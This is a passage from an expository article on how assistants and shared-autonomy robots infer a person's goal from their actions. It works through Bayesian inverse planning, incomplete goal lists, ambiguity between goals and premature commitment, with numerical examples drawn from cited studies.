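# Where intent inference fails for AI assistants that act before being told

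## How an assistant guesses a goal from behaviour

Goal inference, or intent inference, means estimating what a person is trying to achieve from what they do or say. It allows a machine to help someone who has not asked for anything. For example, a household robot can fetch plates for a person who has started taking out forks. Goal inference can also be used only to observe people. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) lists crime detection and traffic monitoring among its uses. An assistant needs the "online" form of the task, in which the system makes a new estimate after each action, so that it can help before the person has finished laying the table.

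*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) describes a helper of this kind, which watches a character do a chore in a simulated apartment and tries to get the chore done sooner. A planning program or a human player controls the character. In one run, the chore was to lay the kitchen table for three. The helper stood idle at first. When the character walked towards the dishwasher, the helper dropped the goals that involved apples or salmon, since the dishwasher held neither. At step 8 the character picked up a fork. The helper then gave table-setting a high probability and went to get a plate, which the character needed. In another run, the helper had already picked up a fork when the character put one on the table. The helper inferred that the chore required no more forks and returned its own to where it had found it.

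Fetching the plate and fetching the spare fork were both unprompted actions, meaning actions an assistant takes without being asked. The spare fork did little harm, partly because the researchers had given the helper a reason to put things back. When they removed that reason, the helper made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment. An override is more serious. It is an action by the assistant that works against what the user is trying to do or has said, such as taking a fork off a table the user has just laid. Puig and colleagues note that helpers acting on uncertain guesses have often undone goals already finished. A correct guess can also lead to an override. If the user has said "leave the plates to me", fetching a plate goes against their words even though it serves their goal.

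### From plan libraries to planning in reverse

Assistants that act before being told descend from plan recognition, the branch of AI that infers a person's goal and intended steps from their actions. Kautz, in *Plan Recognition*, separates "intended" recognition, where the observer can assume that people arrange their actions to make their intentions clear, from "keyhole" recognition, where the observer cannot. Laying a table is normally a keyhole case, because people take out forks to use them, not to show an observer what they intend.

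*Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) describes how early methods, such as Henry Kautz and James Allen's from 1986, searched a library of stored plans for ones that matched the observed actions. If the library contains a plan for laying a table that begins with fetching forks, then fetching a fork counts as a match. But somebody has to supply the plans, and if a person reaches a familiar goal in a way the library doesn't include, their actions match no plan.

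*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) removes the need for a plan library. Its program starts with a list of possible goals and a description of the world, including the available actions and what each requires, changes and costs. It then uses a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a given goal. For each goal, it compares the cost of the lowest-cost plan with the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions, and keeps the goal only if the two are equal. In the paper's example, a person starts in room A of a building and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees the person move from A to B and later from F to G. At least one shortest route to I and one to K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the program rules out C.

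This method lists the goals that remain possible but doesn't show which are likelier. It also assumes that people never waste a step. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) illustrates the problem with a walker who crosses a grid with six possible destinations and reaches one of them, E, by a slightly roundabout path. The path doesn't match a shortest route to any of the six, so the earlier method would have ruled out every goal, including the true one. Ramírez and Geffner therefore treated wasteful routes as improbable instead of impossible.

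Meanwhile, psychologists were proposing that people infer one another's goals in much the same way. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back the other way. An onlooker might think she is behaving erratically, has changed her mind, or has just posted a letter and is off to her next errand. Inverse planning formalises this kind of reasoning by calculating, for each possible goal, how likely a planner with that goal would be to act as observed.

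To test the idea, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. An inverse planning model that held the figure's goal fixed correlated with their ratings at 0.82, and one that let the goal change along the way reached 0.97. These correlations somewhat overstate the support for the theory, because a simple rule based only on the figure's latest move scored 0.96. Cases where the model and the rule disagree provide better evidence. In some of them, the figure walked around a wall even though a gap in the wall offered a shorter route to goal B. Its latest moves then fit A and B equally well, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely, because a figure heading for B would have used the gap. The simple rule rated the two goals about the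 same. So people do consider the whole path, including the routes somebody could have taken but didn't. However, the experiment measured only how well the model agreed with human onlookers, who can be wrong about the goal.

### The calculation

An assistant that works this way combines what it believed before an action with how well each goal explains the action. The combination follows Bayes' rule:

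P(g | a) = P(a | g) × P(g) ÷ Σ P(a | g′) × P(g′)

Here g is one of the goals the assistant considers possible, called candidate goals, and a is the action it has just observed. P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the action. P(a | g) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with goal g would take action a. Σ means the sum over every candidate goal g′, and dividing by this sum makes the probabilities add up to 100%. The result, P(g | a), is the posterior, the probability of the goal once the assistant has taken the action into account. The assistant then uses the posterior as the prior for the next action.

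The likelihood has to come from a theory of how people act. Most of this work uses the Boltzmann model, which borrows its form from physics:

P(a | g) = exp(−β × C(a, g)) ÷ Σ exp(−β × C(a′, g))

C(a, g) is the extra cost of action a for goal g, which is the cost of the lowest-cost way of reaching g that begins with a, minus the cost of the lowest-cost way overall. The best action therefore has an extra cost of zero. Exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, so an action's probability shrinks quickly as its extra cost grows. The sum runs over every action a′ open to the person. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person is assumed to choose the best action for their goal. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely whatever the goal. As β grows, the modelled person comes closer to always choosing the best action.

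Amato and Baisero describe a robot that must open the right one of two doors for a person who is about to leave. Suppose that the person stands in a corridor with a door at each end, that each door is equally likely, and that the only actions are a step left and a step right. A step left costs nothing extra if the person wants the left door. If they want the right door it costs 2 extra, one for the step and one for undoing it. With β = 1, a person who wants the left door steps left with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2)), which is 0.88. A person who wants the right door steps left with probability 0.12. The robot sees a step left. Bayes' rule gives

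0.88 × 0.5 ÷ (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

and one step has raised the left door from 50% to 88%. A second step left would raise it to 98%, while a step back to the right would return it to 50%.

Much of that confidence comes from numbers the robot's designers chose. The same step gives 73% with β = 0.5 and more than 99% with β = 3. The prior matters as much. If the person used the left door only one time in ten, the step would raise that door's probability from 10% to 45%, and the right door would still be more likely.

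Ramírez and Geffner apply the same exponential to a whole stretch of behaviour. For each goal, they compare the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions with the lowest-cost plan that does not. After six steps of the roundabout walk, the lowest-cost route to destination A that fits the path has a cost of about 11.2, and the lowest-cost route that doesn't fit has a cost of about 8.1, a difference of 3.2 before rounding. For destination C the difference is only 0.8. With equal priors and β = 1, that makes C roughly seven and a half times as likely as A. The walker was going to E, but the calculation put C and D in front from step 7, and E led alone only after step 11. An assistant that acted on the leading goal in between would have helped with the wrong one, even though its arithmetic was correct.

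Ramírez and Geffner's method also takes a shortcut: it counts only the best plan that fits the observations and the best plan that doesn't. If four plans tie as the best way to reach a goal and only one fits the observations, their formula treats fitting and not fitting as equally likely, though counting all four would make not fitting three times as likely. They call the shortcut reasonable when better plans are much more likely than worse ones and either each kind has a single best plan or one kind's best plan is better than the other's. Even with the shortcut, the method can take a lot of computing. In one of their tests, someone stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of twenty words, and the program has to identify the word. After seeing a tenth of the actions, a planner that always finds the best plan had the true word among its top-ranked goals every time, but on average six words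 tied for the top, and each problem took close to twenty minutes. A quicker planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds but never had the true word among its top choices at that stage.

### Language models as goal readers

For decades, researchers hand-wrote the candidate goals, the possible actions and the effort each action requires. They now use language models for part of this work. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) used one to translate a plain-English description into code, then ran an ordinary inverse planning program on that code. In one of their puzzles, the gold and silver trophies are behind a yellow door and the bronze is behind a red one, and each key opens only doors of its own colour. Alice picks up a red key, so she probably wants the bronze. Forty-six people judged puzzles like this, and the combined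 system predicted their answers better than a language model alone did.

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) moved the calculation into training. Its model takes a person's observed actions and proposes several goals, with a probability for each. During training, the model gets a higher reward when a planner or another language model rates the observed actions as likely given those goals, so nobody has to label the true goals. Once trained, it produces its estimate in a single pass, quickly enough to help in real time. In the simulated apartments that Puig and colleagues built, a small model trained this way sped up chores by 19.1%. Two much larger general-purpose models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2, sped them up by 17.7% and 9.4% with extended reasoning switched off for speed. On a simpler grid, where a figure brings two coloured blocks together, the trained models sped up the task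 by 23% or more. The two large models gave no speedup there because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked up a block.

Twelve people then did household chores alongside the helper. The trained model gave them a speedup of 19.7%, about the same as it had given the simulated character. Gemini-3-Flash did slightly better at 23.4%, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant with so few people. Speedup is an average over whole tasks, so a helper can score well and still get in someone's way sometimes.

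### Where the guess can fail

An assistant that infers goals with Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on its list, so a goal that is not on the list gets none. The chores in Puig and colleagues' apartments give 661 possible goals, 315 of which are ways of filling a dishwasher. None of the 661 is polishing forks, so when someone takes out the forks to polish them, the assistant will assign the probability to setting the table instead.

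Even when the assistant's list of candidate goals includes the true one, the person's behaviour may fit several of them equally well. Someone holding two forks, for example, could be setting either the dining table or the coffee table. In that situation, Puig and colleagues' helper handed the character two plates and let the character choose the table. Acting on one candidate goal before the evidence distinguishes it from the others is called premature commitment, and it can reduce the benefit of the help. When Zhang and colleagues' model proposed a single goal at each step instead of several, the household speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3%.

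The Boltzmann formula models a person who knows the value of every action and makes mistakes only through random slips. People also make mistakes because planning is hard, so *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models a bounded planner, who plans a limited way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Goals can also change. If the woman in the street has changed her mind, a model with a fixed goal has to treat her turn as noise, and it keeps counting every earlier step as evidence against her new destination.

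A sound posterior doesn't determine what the robot should do. If the left door has a probability of 88%, the robot could open it, ask, or wait for another step. The best choice depends on how much trouble opening the wrong door would cause and how much time the person would lose by waiting, and Bayes' rule includes neither.

The helper in the apartments had its own body and could put the spare fork back. Under shared autonomy, by contrast, a person's input and an assistant's action together control one machine, such as a robot arm. The assistant moves the arm based on its guess while the person is still steering, and if the guess is wrong, the person has to work against the arm to reach their goal.

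## When the user's goal is missing from the assistant's list

Designers usually write an assistant's list of candidate goals before anyone uses it, so sooner or later a user will want something that isn't on the list. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) notes that the standard definition of goal recognition, from Ramírez and Geffner, assumes the list contains a goal that explains the observed actions. When that assumption is false, the assistant can become confident in a goal the user doesn't have.

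### Why the wrong goal looks certain

In a hypothetical example, a person steers a robot gripper towards a mug 12 cm straight ahead. A jar stands 5 cm to the left of the mug and a bottle stands 9 cm to the right. The robot's list of possible goals contains the jar and the bottle but not the mug.

The direct route to the jar is 13 cm long. When the gripper arrives at the mug it has travelled 12 cm and is still 5 cm from the jar, so a person who wanted the jar would have wasted 4 cm. The direct route to the bottle is 15 cm, and by the same reasoning a person who wanted the bottle would have wasted 6 cm. If the two goals start out equally likely, β = 1 and each wasted centimetre costs 1, the probability of the jar is

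exp(−4) ÷ (exp(−4) + exp(−6)) = 0.88

Neither goal explains the path well. Since exp(−4) is about 0.018, a person heading for the jar would be about 55 times more likely to take the direct route than this one. But dividing by the total removes this information and keeps only the comparison between the jar and the bottle. If the wasted distance had been 14 cm for the jar and 16 cm for the bottle, the jar's probability would still be 88%.

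More evidence makes the error worse. If the person reaches for the mug three times in the same way, and the robot treats all three reaches as evidence about one goal, the probability it assigns to the jar rises to 99.8%. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a general result that Berk proved in 1966: when the truth is missing from the list, beliefs converge to certainty in the listed option whose predictions come closest to the truth. If the mug stood exactly halfway between the jar and the bottle, each would stay at 50%. That looks like ordinary uncertainty, but waiting for more evidence would not resolve it.

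Measures of uncertainty that use only the posterior also can't detect that the user's goal is missing from the list. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) sets a robot's level of autonomy by the entropy of its belief, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible intents. In its experiments, this cut the time to retrieve objects by at least 61% compared with two other methods. But low entropy shows only that one candidate is much more probable than the others, and it would be close to zero after the third reach for the mug.

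### The Utah experiment

In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues at the University of Utah (2025) measured how an incomplete list affects people. Eighteen users steered a robot arm with a joystick in three tasks. They did each task without assistance, with assistance based on a list of object positions supplied in advance, and with assistance based on objects the robot found through its wrist camera.

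Both kinds of assistance gave each candidate object g a confidence score:

c(g) = 0.3 × (u_h · u_g) + 0.7 × exp(−d(g))

Here u_h is the user's joystick command and u_g is a step of length one from the gripper towards the object. Their dot product, u_h · u_g, is positive when the user pushes towards the object and negative when the user pushes away. The distance from the gripper to the object is d(g), so the second term grows as the gripper gets closer. The researchers chose the weights 0.3 and 0.7 after a small pilot study. The robot picked the object with the highest score and blended its own command, u_r, with the user's:

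u = (1 − α) × u_h + α × u_r

The robot's share, α, rose with its confidence but never went above 0.8, because earlier studies had found that users want to keep some control. At 0.8, if the user and the robot push equally hard in opposite directions, the arm still moves the robot's way at 60% of full strength.

Unlike posterior probabilities, these scores don't have to add up to 100%, so in principle every object could score low. But distance counts for most of the score. When the gripper is right next to a listed object, that object still scores 0.4 even if the user pushes directly away from it at full strength (counting a full push as 1).

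The "deceptive grasping" task exploited this weakness. The target stood behind and between two other objects, and the supplied list contained only those two. The robot kept pulling the gripper towards one or the other while the user tried to steer between them. One user decided that the task was impossible and said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" Users took significantly longer with this assistance than with none. Their average ratings, out of 7, were:

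| | No assistance | Incomplete list | Objects found by camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot recognised the objective | 2.44 | 2.05 | 5.05 |
| Speed | 4.61 | 2.06 | 5.17 |
| Helpfulness | 2.06 | 1.83 | 5.16 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.33 | 2.06 | 5.06 |
| Frustration | 1.61 | 5.28 | 2.11 |

No user preferred the assistance that relied on the incomplete list. Most preferred the camera version, and 38% preferred no assistance. The researchers designed the task to be easy by hand and misleading for the robot, so the results show how much harm an incomplete list can do, but not how often that would happen in a home.

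The supplied list worked better in the other two tasks. In one, users moved two objects onto pedestals and the list was complete. The camera version was faster than no assistance, and its time was within about 10% of the time with the perfect list. In the other, users shelved bottled drinks while another person kept unloading more onto the table, so the list was right at first and then went out of date. Both kinds of assistance were better than none, and the difference between them in time and effort was not statistically significant. Outdated positions evidently hurt performance much less than the omission of an object that sat between two listed ones.

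The camera version counts the objects in view with an image-recognition program and sorts the camera's depth readings into that many clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a candidate goal. This method finds objects that nobody listed, but it can identify only objects to pick up. The researchers still had to supply the places where users could put things down. If a user wanted to push a bottle aside, no cluster would represent that goal.

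Three of the 18 users preferred to work without assistance in every task, even the one with the perfect list, so a better list would not have solved the problem for them. Their average trust rating was 6.0 for working alone, 3.8 for the supplied list and 4.0 for the camera.

### Checking whether any goal fits

An assistant could also test whether any of its candidate goals explains the user's behaviour, and help less when none does. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for robots that learn from people's corrections. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot has no concept of distance from the table. A standard method would treat the push as evidence for one of the preferences the robot can represent.

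Bobu and colleagues instead had the robot estimate the rationality parameter, β, from the person's behaviour, on the reasoning that if a person looks careless whatever goal the robot considers, the goals are probably wrong. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, applied this to shared control of an arm. For each listed goal, their system calculates

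β̂ = t × k ÷ (2 × (λ + W))

W is the cost wasted so far if the person has that goal, t is the number of time steps, k is the number of dimensions in the arm's movement, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate finite when W is 0. Little waste per step gives a high β̂. The user's share of control is 1 ÷ β̂, capped at 100%. With β̂ = 4 for the most likely goal, the robot takes 75% of the control, and with β̂ = 1 or less it takes none. In the mug example, a path that wasted 14 cm if the jar were the goal would give a much lower β̂ than one that wasted 4 cm, although the posterior would be the same.

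Zurek and colleagues compared the two measures by moving a simulated arm along the best path to a goal that was not on the assistant's list. The posterior for one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1, so an assistant that used the posterior to set its share of control would have left the user with none. The β̂ estimates stayed low for both listed goals, so with them the user would have kept full control.

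Eleven people then steered the simulated arm with a keyboard. When their goal was on the list, the new method did about as well as ordinary blending, in which the robot helps more as the gripper nears the most likely goal. In two other tasks, reaching an unknown spot and pouring from a cup, the goal was not on the list. There, the new method required fewer key presses than ordinary blending and kept the arm closer to the intended path. Its results were about the same as with no assistance, because the robot had mostly stopped helping. Ordinary blending produced the smoothest movement in the pouring task, apparently because it forced users to the wrong place and stopped them from pouring.

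Users had to demonstrate a new task five times to get help with it. The robot learned a cost function from the demonstrations and added the task to its list. Users then needed fewer key presses on both tasks than they did without assistance, and their pouring movements became more efficient. Reaching the unknown spot became easier but not more accurate.

The check can go wrong in two directions. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very unsteady user pursuing a listed goal may look like someone with a new one, and the robot would withdraw its help from a person who particularly needs it. The check can also mistake a new goal for slight unsteadiness. When a user is halfway to the mug, their path would have wasted only 0.8 cm if they wanted the jar, which is easy to attribute to an imprecise hand. Bobu and colleagues expect this error to become more common as the list grows, because a longer list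 is more likely to contain something that roughly fits. They think only much more input from the user can resolve it. Sometimes there is nothing to detect yet, because someone who takes out forks to polish them has so far done exactly what a person laying the table would do.

### Proposing goals as the evidence arrives

Listing every possible goal in advance soon becomes impractical. Nine to eleven lettered blocks can spell about 150 to 800 English words, and a Minecraft building game used for training assistants has more than 10^400 possible goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) therefore used a program to generate candidate goals as it observed someone stacking blocks to spell a word.

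After each move, the program looks at the letters stacked so far and uses statistics about English spelling to propose a few words the person may be spelling. It then uses inverse planning to judge how well each word explains all the moves so far, and samples a small, fixed number of words to keep, favouring those that best explain the moves. For example, if someone puts "i" on top of "nk", the program may propose "pink". If the person next puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" becomes unlikely, because anyone spelling it would have to take the "t" off again.

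The researchers compared the program with 100 people who typed guesses as they watched. Its guesses were closer to people's guesses than those of two alternatives, one that checked every possible word and one that proposed words without planning. Keeping two words at a time, the program gave the true word an average probability of 17.7% and took 0.08 seconds per move, compared with 15.3% and 7.3 seconds when the same planner checked every word.

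Unusual goals remain a problem. When the word was "chump", the moves also suggested "jump" and "hump". Most people didn't think of "chump" until the twelfth and last step, and neither did the program with two guesses. The program that checked every word gave "chump" a noticeable probability by step 10. Until a guessing program proposes the true goal, it is no better off than a program with a fixed list that lacks it. The guessing program also proposes only English words, so it would misread a person who was building a tall tower.

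### Language models as a source of goals

A language model can suggest what someone holding oats and fruit might be making. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) used this ability to build a cooking assistant, described in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. The person states a loose preference, such as something sweet and healthy, and starts to cook. The model lists dishes that fit both the preference and the person's actions, and revises the list as the person cooks.

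In 967 simulated sessions, the assistant caused an average of 4.90 unnecessary steps per meal when it had to think of the dishes itself, and 1.92 when it had the full list of 30 recipes. Allowing it to ask questions reduced these figures to 4.10 and 1.64. The full list had an advantage because the simulated cook always made one of its 30 recipes. The assistant was also slow, taking 12 to 14 seconds per step in trials with a real robot.

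*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that can interpret images to list tasks for a mobile robot from what its camera sees. A second model watches how the user steers and picks a task from the list. If enough repeated runs pick the same task, the robot suggests it aloud, and the user accepts or rejects it with a key press. Thirteen people completed 88.9% of their tasks with this system and 76.4% by steering alone. With two older methods that inferred the target from the gripper's movements, they completed 45.0% and 40.3%. In one test, a method of this kind predicted that the user would pour pasta into a box of sweetener, because the gripper had moved closer to the box than to the pan.

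The second model is instructed to choose only from the list. If the first model leaves out the user's goal, repeated runs can all select the same wrong task. The key press limits the damage to an interruption. The robot also has only eight skills, so it may identify a goal correctly and still be unable to carry it out.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) removes the forced choice by adding "an option not listed here" to the plans a language model proposes for the robot's next step. The robot asks a person for help when more than one choice remains plausible. An inverse planner can't use such an option so easily, because it would have to predict how a person with an unspecified goal would act. The language model can judge the option without that prediction, but the safeguard depends on the model detecting when its own suggestions are inadequate.

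In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model repeatedly suggests goals for a robot arm, and the system compares the user's joystick movements with the action it would take for each goal. If the user's direction is more than 90 degrees from every suggested action, the robot returns full control and the model suggests goals again. This check is lenient. With direct routes to the jar and the bottle as the suggested actions, a user steering straight to the mug would never trigger it. However, a mistake has little effect because the robot's share of control is never more than 10%.

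Twelve people tried this system, Liu and colleagues' system, a third system and unassisted steering. Eleven preferred the new system, even though their success rates and completion times were similar to those without assistance. It did reduce the time they spent working the joystick. Users complained that Liu and colleagues' system "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal", and its wrong guesses made tasks take longer. In Liu and colleagues' own study, however, users finished sooner with the system than without it, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the tasks and the robot's skills.

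Fu and colleagues' system is also biased towards ordinary goals. It queries the language model many times in parallel and generally discards any goal suggested only once. This keeps the list short, but a user with an unusual plan for the sponge will probably have to carry it out without help.

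## When the same actions fit several goals

An assistant can have the right goal on its list and still be unable to identify it, because people with different goals often begin the same way. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure of how long this ambiguity can last. In its example, passengers enter an airport hall through a single entrance and take a shortest route to either the domestic or the international gates, which are on opposite sides of the far end. They can walk straight ahead for four steps before having to turn, so an observer may have to wait that long to learn where they are going.

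The measure is called worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd:

wcd = the length of the longest sequence of actions that begins an optimal plan for at least two goals

In the airport, this value is 4. If there are more than two goals, the observer can calculate the value for each pair and take the largest. Once a person has taken more steps than this, at most one goal on the list is still consistent with an optimal plan. There may be none if the person has wasted a step or wants something that isn't on the list.

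Suppose someone is laying either the kitchen table or the coffee table, and each job takes ten steps. The first six are the same for both: open the cupboard, take out two plates, close the cupboard, open the drawer, take out two forks, close the drawer. At the seventh step the person walks towards one of the tables. If they are equally likely to take the first six steps whichever table they want, the likelihoods in Bayes' rule cancel out and the posterior equals the prior. An assistant that started at 50% for the kitchen table is still at 50% after six steps, and no algorithm could do better from those steps alone. Other information can help. If the person eats at the kitchen table nine evenings in ten, the assistant can start at 90% and stay there.

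The assistant can also take actions that help with both goals. If both tables need glasses, it can fetch the glasses during the first six steps. Puig and colleagues' helper did something similar when it handed two plates to the character and let the character choose the table. A robot arm can sometimes move in a direction that suits every likely target.

Worst-case distinctiveness measures when an observer can be certain of someone's goal, but probabilities may shift before then. Suppose international passengers could turn off at any of four points along the hall, and half of those remaining did so at each point, while domestic passengers all had to walk to the end. Someone who passed all four turnings could still be going to either set of gates. But only one international passenger in 16 would have walked that far, so if both destinations were equally likely at the start, there would now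 be a 94% chance that the person was going to the domestic gates.

### Changing the surroundings

Keren and colleagues wanted to shorten the ambiguous stretch by redesigning the place where people act. In the airport, one barrier in front of the entrance makes passengers turn left or right immediately. This cuts wcd from 4 to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to any gate. At home, keeping the coffee-table plates in the living room would make the two table-laying plans differ from the first step.

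Their program looks for the smallest set of actions to ban that reduces wcd as far as possible without lengthening anyone's shortest route. Often no such set exists. On test problems taken from Ramírez and Geffner's work, the program found an improvement in 47% of problems in one grid world, 21% in another, 14% in a delivery task and 9% in spelling words with blocks.

The barrier also depends on passengers never wasting a step. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) considers passengers who might stray from the shortest route by up to two steps. The wcd then rises to 6, and the single barrier doesn't reduce it, but three barriers reduce it to 0. The paper also tested up to four changes to each problem, including rules about the order of actions. In grid navigation with perfectly efficient walkers, these changes shortened the ambiguous stretch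 in 82% of problems, but only by an average of 1.3 steps, from an average of about 10.

In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested redesign on people. They first had 200 online workers move a figure through small grids to a given goal. A model that assumed shortest paths predicted 71% of the workers' moves, and a neural network trained on other workers' moves predicted 84%. They then used the network to redesign 30 new grids so that people with different goals would take different paths sooner.

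Another 200 workers each saw either the original grids or one of three redesigned sets. In the grids redesigned with the network, workers with different goals shared fewer opening moves, and a Bayesian program could infer their goals more accurately from part of the path. The program used the same network to judge how likely each move was, which may have favoured those grids, but this doesn't affect the count of shared moves. However, the researchers allowed up to 20 changes to a grid of 36 squares, and few people would alter their kitchen that much to help a robot infer what they were cooking. The method also doesn't limit how much longer the changes can make people's routes.

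Sometimes goals look alike only because the assistant can't see everything, so it may need another sensor. In Keren and colleagues' grid problems with some moves hidden from the observer, adding sensors shortened the ambiguous stretch in 84% of cases, compared with 67% for banning moves. Sensors leave people free to move as they like but put them under more surveillance. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) describes how designers can use similar methods to keep people's goals private instead.

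An assistant could also move to get a better view. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) develops a method for observers that choose their own actions to learn more about someone's goal. This helps when the action that would reveal the goal happens out of sight, but a closer look at someone taking forks from a drawer won't show which table they're for.

### Clearer movements and spoken instructions

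People can make their goals clearer by changing how they move, though most of the evidence comes from the reverse case, in which a person watches a robot. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion, which an observer who already knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Their experiments confirmed that the two can conflict.

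For example, suppose two cups stand 12 cm ahead of a hand, one 5 cm to the left and the other 5 cm to the right, and the hand is reaching for the right-hand cup. With β = 1 and a penalty of 1 per wasted centimetre, moving 2 cm straight towards that cup gives it a 66% probability of being the goal. Moving 2 cm directly to the right instead gives it 82% and makes the whole reach only about 1.4 cm longer.

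Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, wrote a program that finds such movements. It scores a path by the average probability an observer would give to the true goal along the way, with more weight on the early parts. For a movement in three parts weighted 3, 2 and 1, probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90% give a score of 63%. A more exaggerated movement with probabilities of 70%, 90% and 95% scores 81%.

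Without a limit, the program can keep raising the score by exaggerating the path more and more. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how much effort a path could use, and tested seven versions with different limits. They showed 297 people a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and asked them to stop the video when they felt sure of the goal. Moderately exaggerated paths did significantly better than the direct one, but exaggerating further eventually stopped helping. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were most confident when the exaggeration was moderate, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal when it was extreme.

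The calculation works just as well when a machine watches a person. But the user would have to know that the assistant is watching and which goals it is considering, and then move less efficiently to help it. An assistant that checks whether any listed goal fits, as Zurek and colleagues' system does, could also mistake the longer, exaggerated path for a sign that the user wants something that isn't on the list.

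Speaking usually takes less effort. In the table-laying example, suppose that after the sixth step the person says, "Could you bring the cushions?" If 20% of people laying the coffee table would say this, and 2% of people laying the kitchen table would, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the person is laying the coffee table rises from 50% to 91%. Actions can also clarify words. "Could you get the forks?" doesn't specify how many, but if the speaker has just put out three plates, they probably want three.

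*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that infers a person's goal from both their actions and their words. The assistant assumes that the person has a joint plan in mind for the two of them and gives instructions that communicate part of it. For each candidate goal, it uses inverse planning to estimate how likely the person's actions are and a language model to estimate how likely their words are. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal, averaged over the candidate goals.

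In tests on puzzles with locked doors and keys, and on chores in a simulated home, the method was more accurate and more helpful than inverse planning from actions alone, a system that followed instructions literally, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. Its inferences were also close to those of human raters. The method requires the user to say something, so it doesn't help an assistant watching someone who works in silence.

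### Acting too early, too late or in circles

If the ambiguity remains, the assistant has to decide how long to wait. Suppose the assistant and the person split any remaining work equally. If the assistant waits until the seventh step of the table-laying reveals the goal, only three steps remain and the job takes 8.5 steps instead of ten. If it picks a table at the start and is right, the job takes five. If it is wrong, the person might do all ten steps and spend another four retrieving things from the wrong table, for a total of 14.

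With even odds, guessing takes 9.5 steps on average, which is worse than waiting. If a mistake added only one extra step, guessing would take eight on average and would be better than waiting. How confident the assistant should be before acting therefore depends on how much extra work its mistakes cause.

Zhang and colleagues measure help by speedup, which is the time the task takes alone divided by the time it takes with help, minus one. In this example, a right guess gives a speedup of 100%, a wrong guess gives −29%, and waiting gives 18%. Guessing averages 36%, twice the figure for waiting, even though the task takes longer on average when the assistant guesses. Average speedup can therefore make an assistant that guesses recklessly look better than one that waits.

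Picking a table at the start is an example of premature commitment. The inference program can make the same mistake before the assistant does anything. In *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, Vered and Kaminka (2017) let their program delete a goal when the latest movement points more than 120 degrees away from the planned route to it. This can save a lot of computing time, since their basic method needs 510 runs of a planner for ten goals and 50 observations. But the deletion is permanent. If someone on the way to the kitchen table turns back for a forgotten glass, the program may delete the true goal and never recover it, whatever the person does next.

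Some programs favour one goal before the person has done anything. Wilken and colleagues identified this problem in methods that use landmarks, which are waypoints that every plan for a goal must pass through. These methods score a goal by the share of its landmarks already reached, and some count facts that were true from the start. If ten such facts count towards every goal, a goal with two further landmarks starts at 83%, while a goal with ten more starts at 50%. Wilken and colleagues found that ignoring the starting facts improved recognition. One version of the method also gives less weight to landmarks that many goals share, so opening a cupboard that four goals require counts a quarter as much as an action that only one goal requires.

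An assistant can also fail by changing its guess too often. Suppose a helper has a red block four steps to its left and a blue block four steps to its right. If its best guess alternates between red and blue, it steps left, then right, then left again, and never reaches either block. It would be more useful if it picked one at random and kept going. Small changes in probability can cause this, because a shift from 51% to 49% changes which of two goals is more likely.

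Vered and Kaminka's program has a rule that they introduced to save time but that also makes such reversals less common. The program keeps its current ranking as long as the newest observation lies closer to the planned route for the leading goal than to the route for any other goal. They score a program on how early it settles on the right goal and on how often it ranks that goal first. A program that keeps switching between two goals could be right half the time and still settle on the right one only at the end.

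### Training a model to keep several goals open

MindZero, Zhang and colleagues' method for training a language model to propose several goals at once, discourages premature commitment through its reward:

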